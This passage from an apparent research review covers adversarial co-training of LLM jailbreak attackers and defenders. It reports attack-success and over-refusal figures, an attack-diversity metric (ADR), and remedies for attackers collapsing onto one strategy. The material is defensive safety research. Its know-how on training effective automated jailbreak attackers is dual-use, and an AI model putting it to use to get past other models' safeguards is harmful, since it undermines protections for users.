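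Bullwinkel and colleagues removed these components one at a time, using three runs for each version. Every run was stable. Attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with all components (standard deviation 5.4 points), 32.1% without attacker pretraining (16.9), and 30.4% without separate normalization (14.9). Each difference from the full version is about one standard error. The larger spread without them suggests that the components make good results more repeatable, but three runs are too few to be sure.

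The next table compares the three methods with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The "Evaluation" column shows which project's tests produced the numbers. The first four result columns give attack success in percent, and the last two give the percentage of harmless requests answered.

| Defender | Evaluation | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
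|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AdvGame | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 100.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 | 94.4 |
| Original | AdvGRPO | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 | 99.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | AdvGRPO | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | AdvGRPO | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

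Over-refusal on XSTest is about the same for AdvGame and AdvGRPO. Relative to the original model, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 1.2 points with AdvGame, while AdvGRPO lost none with the smaller attacker and 2.0 points with the larger one. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their AdvGRPO defenders answer more of these requests than AdvGame's do, but the raw figures aren't comparable because the original model scored 95.6% in their evaluation and 82.4% in AdvGame's. Over-refusal also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered from 98.8% to 69.9%.

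The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but neither AdvGRPO defender did well on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker had settled on too few kinds of attack to prepare the defender for unfamiliar ones.

### Measuring attack diversity

An attacker that repeats one successful prompt is like a generator with mode collapse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss of diversity during co-training. Tava used different models to try to reproduce the finding of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who, like Tava, work at Microsoft.

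The measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), compares the trained attacker with its untrained version:

1. Each attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests.
2. A sentence encoder turns every attack into a vector.
3. For each request $b$, calculate the average cosine distance $d_b$ between all pairs of valid attacks. Eight attacks make 28 pairs.
4. Add these averages over the requests, and divide the trained attacker's total by the untrained attacker's:

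$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks for each request are as varied as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of that variety is gone. ADR detects repetition only within a request, so an attacker that used the same eight approaches for every request could still score 1.

Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO against a smaller defender that learned by DPO. Each round had two attacker updates and one defender update. The attacker's only reward was success, and four stabilizers kept its updates under control:

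- A constant divisor for the loss removed a bias toward long outputs.
- Each update used between 64 and 512 informative attacks, or was skipped.
- The learning rate rose gradually over the first four optimizer steps.
- Clipping limited how far the probability of each token could usefully move during an update.

The table gives the results for all three runs after 12 rounds. Success is the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the original, frozen defender. The length-matched version compares only attacks of similar length.

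| Run | ADR (95% interval) | Length-matched ADR (95% interval) | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0% | 77% |

The attacker lost more than a third of its variety even though training was stable throughout, with no skipped updates and almost all attacks valid. ADR first rose to 1.41 in one run and 1.66 in another before falling. The share of near-duplicate pairs rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

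The decline may be partly due to length, because trained attacks were longer, and longer attacks tended to be closer together in the encoder's space even before training. Matching for length raised the final ADR values by 0.07 to 0.09. Their intervals then extended above 0.75, Tava's threshold for a clear reduction, but stayed below 1. This is good evidence that variety fell, though the exact size of the drop is less certain.

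Tava ended training after round 12, partly because of the budget and partly because all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75 at a late checkpoint. Tava drew the final attacks after that decision, but from the same attackers and for the same requests. ADR fluctuated between checkpoints, so stopping at a low point makes the intervals understate the uncertainty. Tava acknowledges this and did not score the test requests held back for later evaluation.

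The experiment also had no run against a frozen defender, so it can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing or GRPO would have caused it anyway. It didn't include a run without the stabilizers either, so it can't show whether or how they affected the narrowing.

ADR also misses part of what changed. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven broad categories, and one category's share rose from 14% in the first three training batches to 63% in the last three. But at the end, the leading category accounted for 79% of successful attacks in the first run and only 32% in the third, although the two runs had nearly the same ADR.

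### Why attackers narrow, and whether co-training helps

The objective itself favors narrowing. Paulus and colleagues use the known solution for an attacker that maximizes a reward $R$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$\rho^*(x)\propto\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose two kinds of attack were equally common before training, and their average rewards are now 0.8 and 0.6. With $\beta=0.1$, the best attacker uses the first $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the second. With $\beta=0.005$, the weight in Tava's experiment, the ratio is $e^{40}$, and the second kind practically disappears. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes these numbers, but training still favors the single most successful approach. The same is true of training a GAN generator against a fixed discriminator.

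A defender that learns should counteract this by making the popular attack less successful. Self-RedTeam provides some evidence. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on sentence embeddings. However, self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, so an adapting defender alone wasn't enough to keep attacks diverse.

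Self-RedTeam and Tava may have reached conflicting results because the balance between attacker and defender differed. In Tava's runs, the attacker's typical success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Its favored attacks kept earning reward, so training put little pressure on the attacker to change. In Self-RedTeam, the defender won more often as training went on. The studies also differ in their prompts, algorithms and measures of diversity, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the defender's strength.

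### Remedies for lost diversity

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods for keeping a model's word choices varied. The first adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The bonus applies to the first five tokens and only when entropy falls below a limit. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales each token's update so that updates that raise entropy balance those that lower it. Both tests trained only the attacker, against a frozen GPT-4.1. Self-BLEU measures how much the attacks' wording overlaps, so a lower score means more varied attacks.

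| Training | Token entropy | Attack success (%) | Self-BLEU | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.02 | 83.9 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus varied the wording but lowered attack success by ten points, and the attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies. The bonus was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made entropy explode and the text became incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy stable but left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can phrase one strategy in many ways, so it can vary its tokens without varying its strategy.

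Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attacks whose strategies differ from those of earlier attacks or of others in the same group. Minibatch discrimination and PacGAN use a similar idea. Other researchers already use such rewards when they train attackers or search for attacks without training a defender alongside them. Tava lists three examples: curiosity-driven red teaming, which adds a novelty objective; Rainbow Teaming, which searches for attacks that are successful and different from one another; and a method by Beutel and colleagues that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts.

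None of the three co-training systems includes a reward of this kind. Its effect would depend on how it measured novelty. The entropy bonus increased embedding distance while the attacker's strategies stayed much the same, so a novelty reward based only on embeddings could encourage the attacker to reword old attacks.
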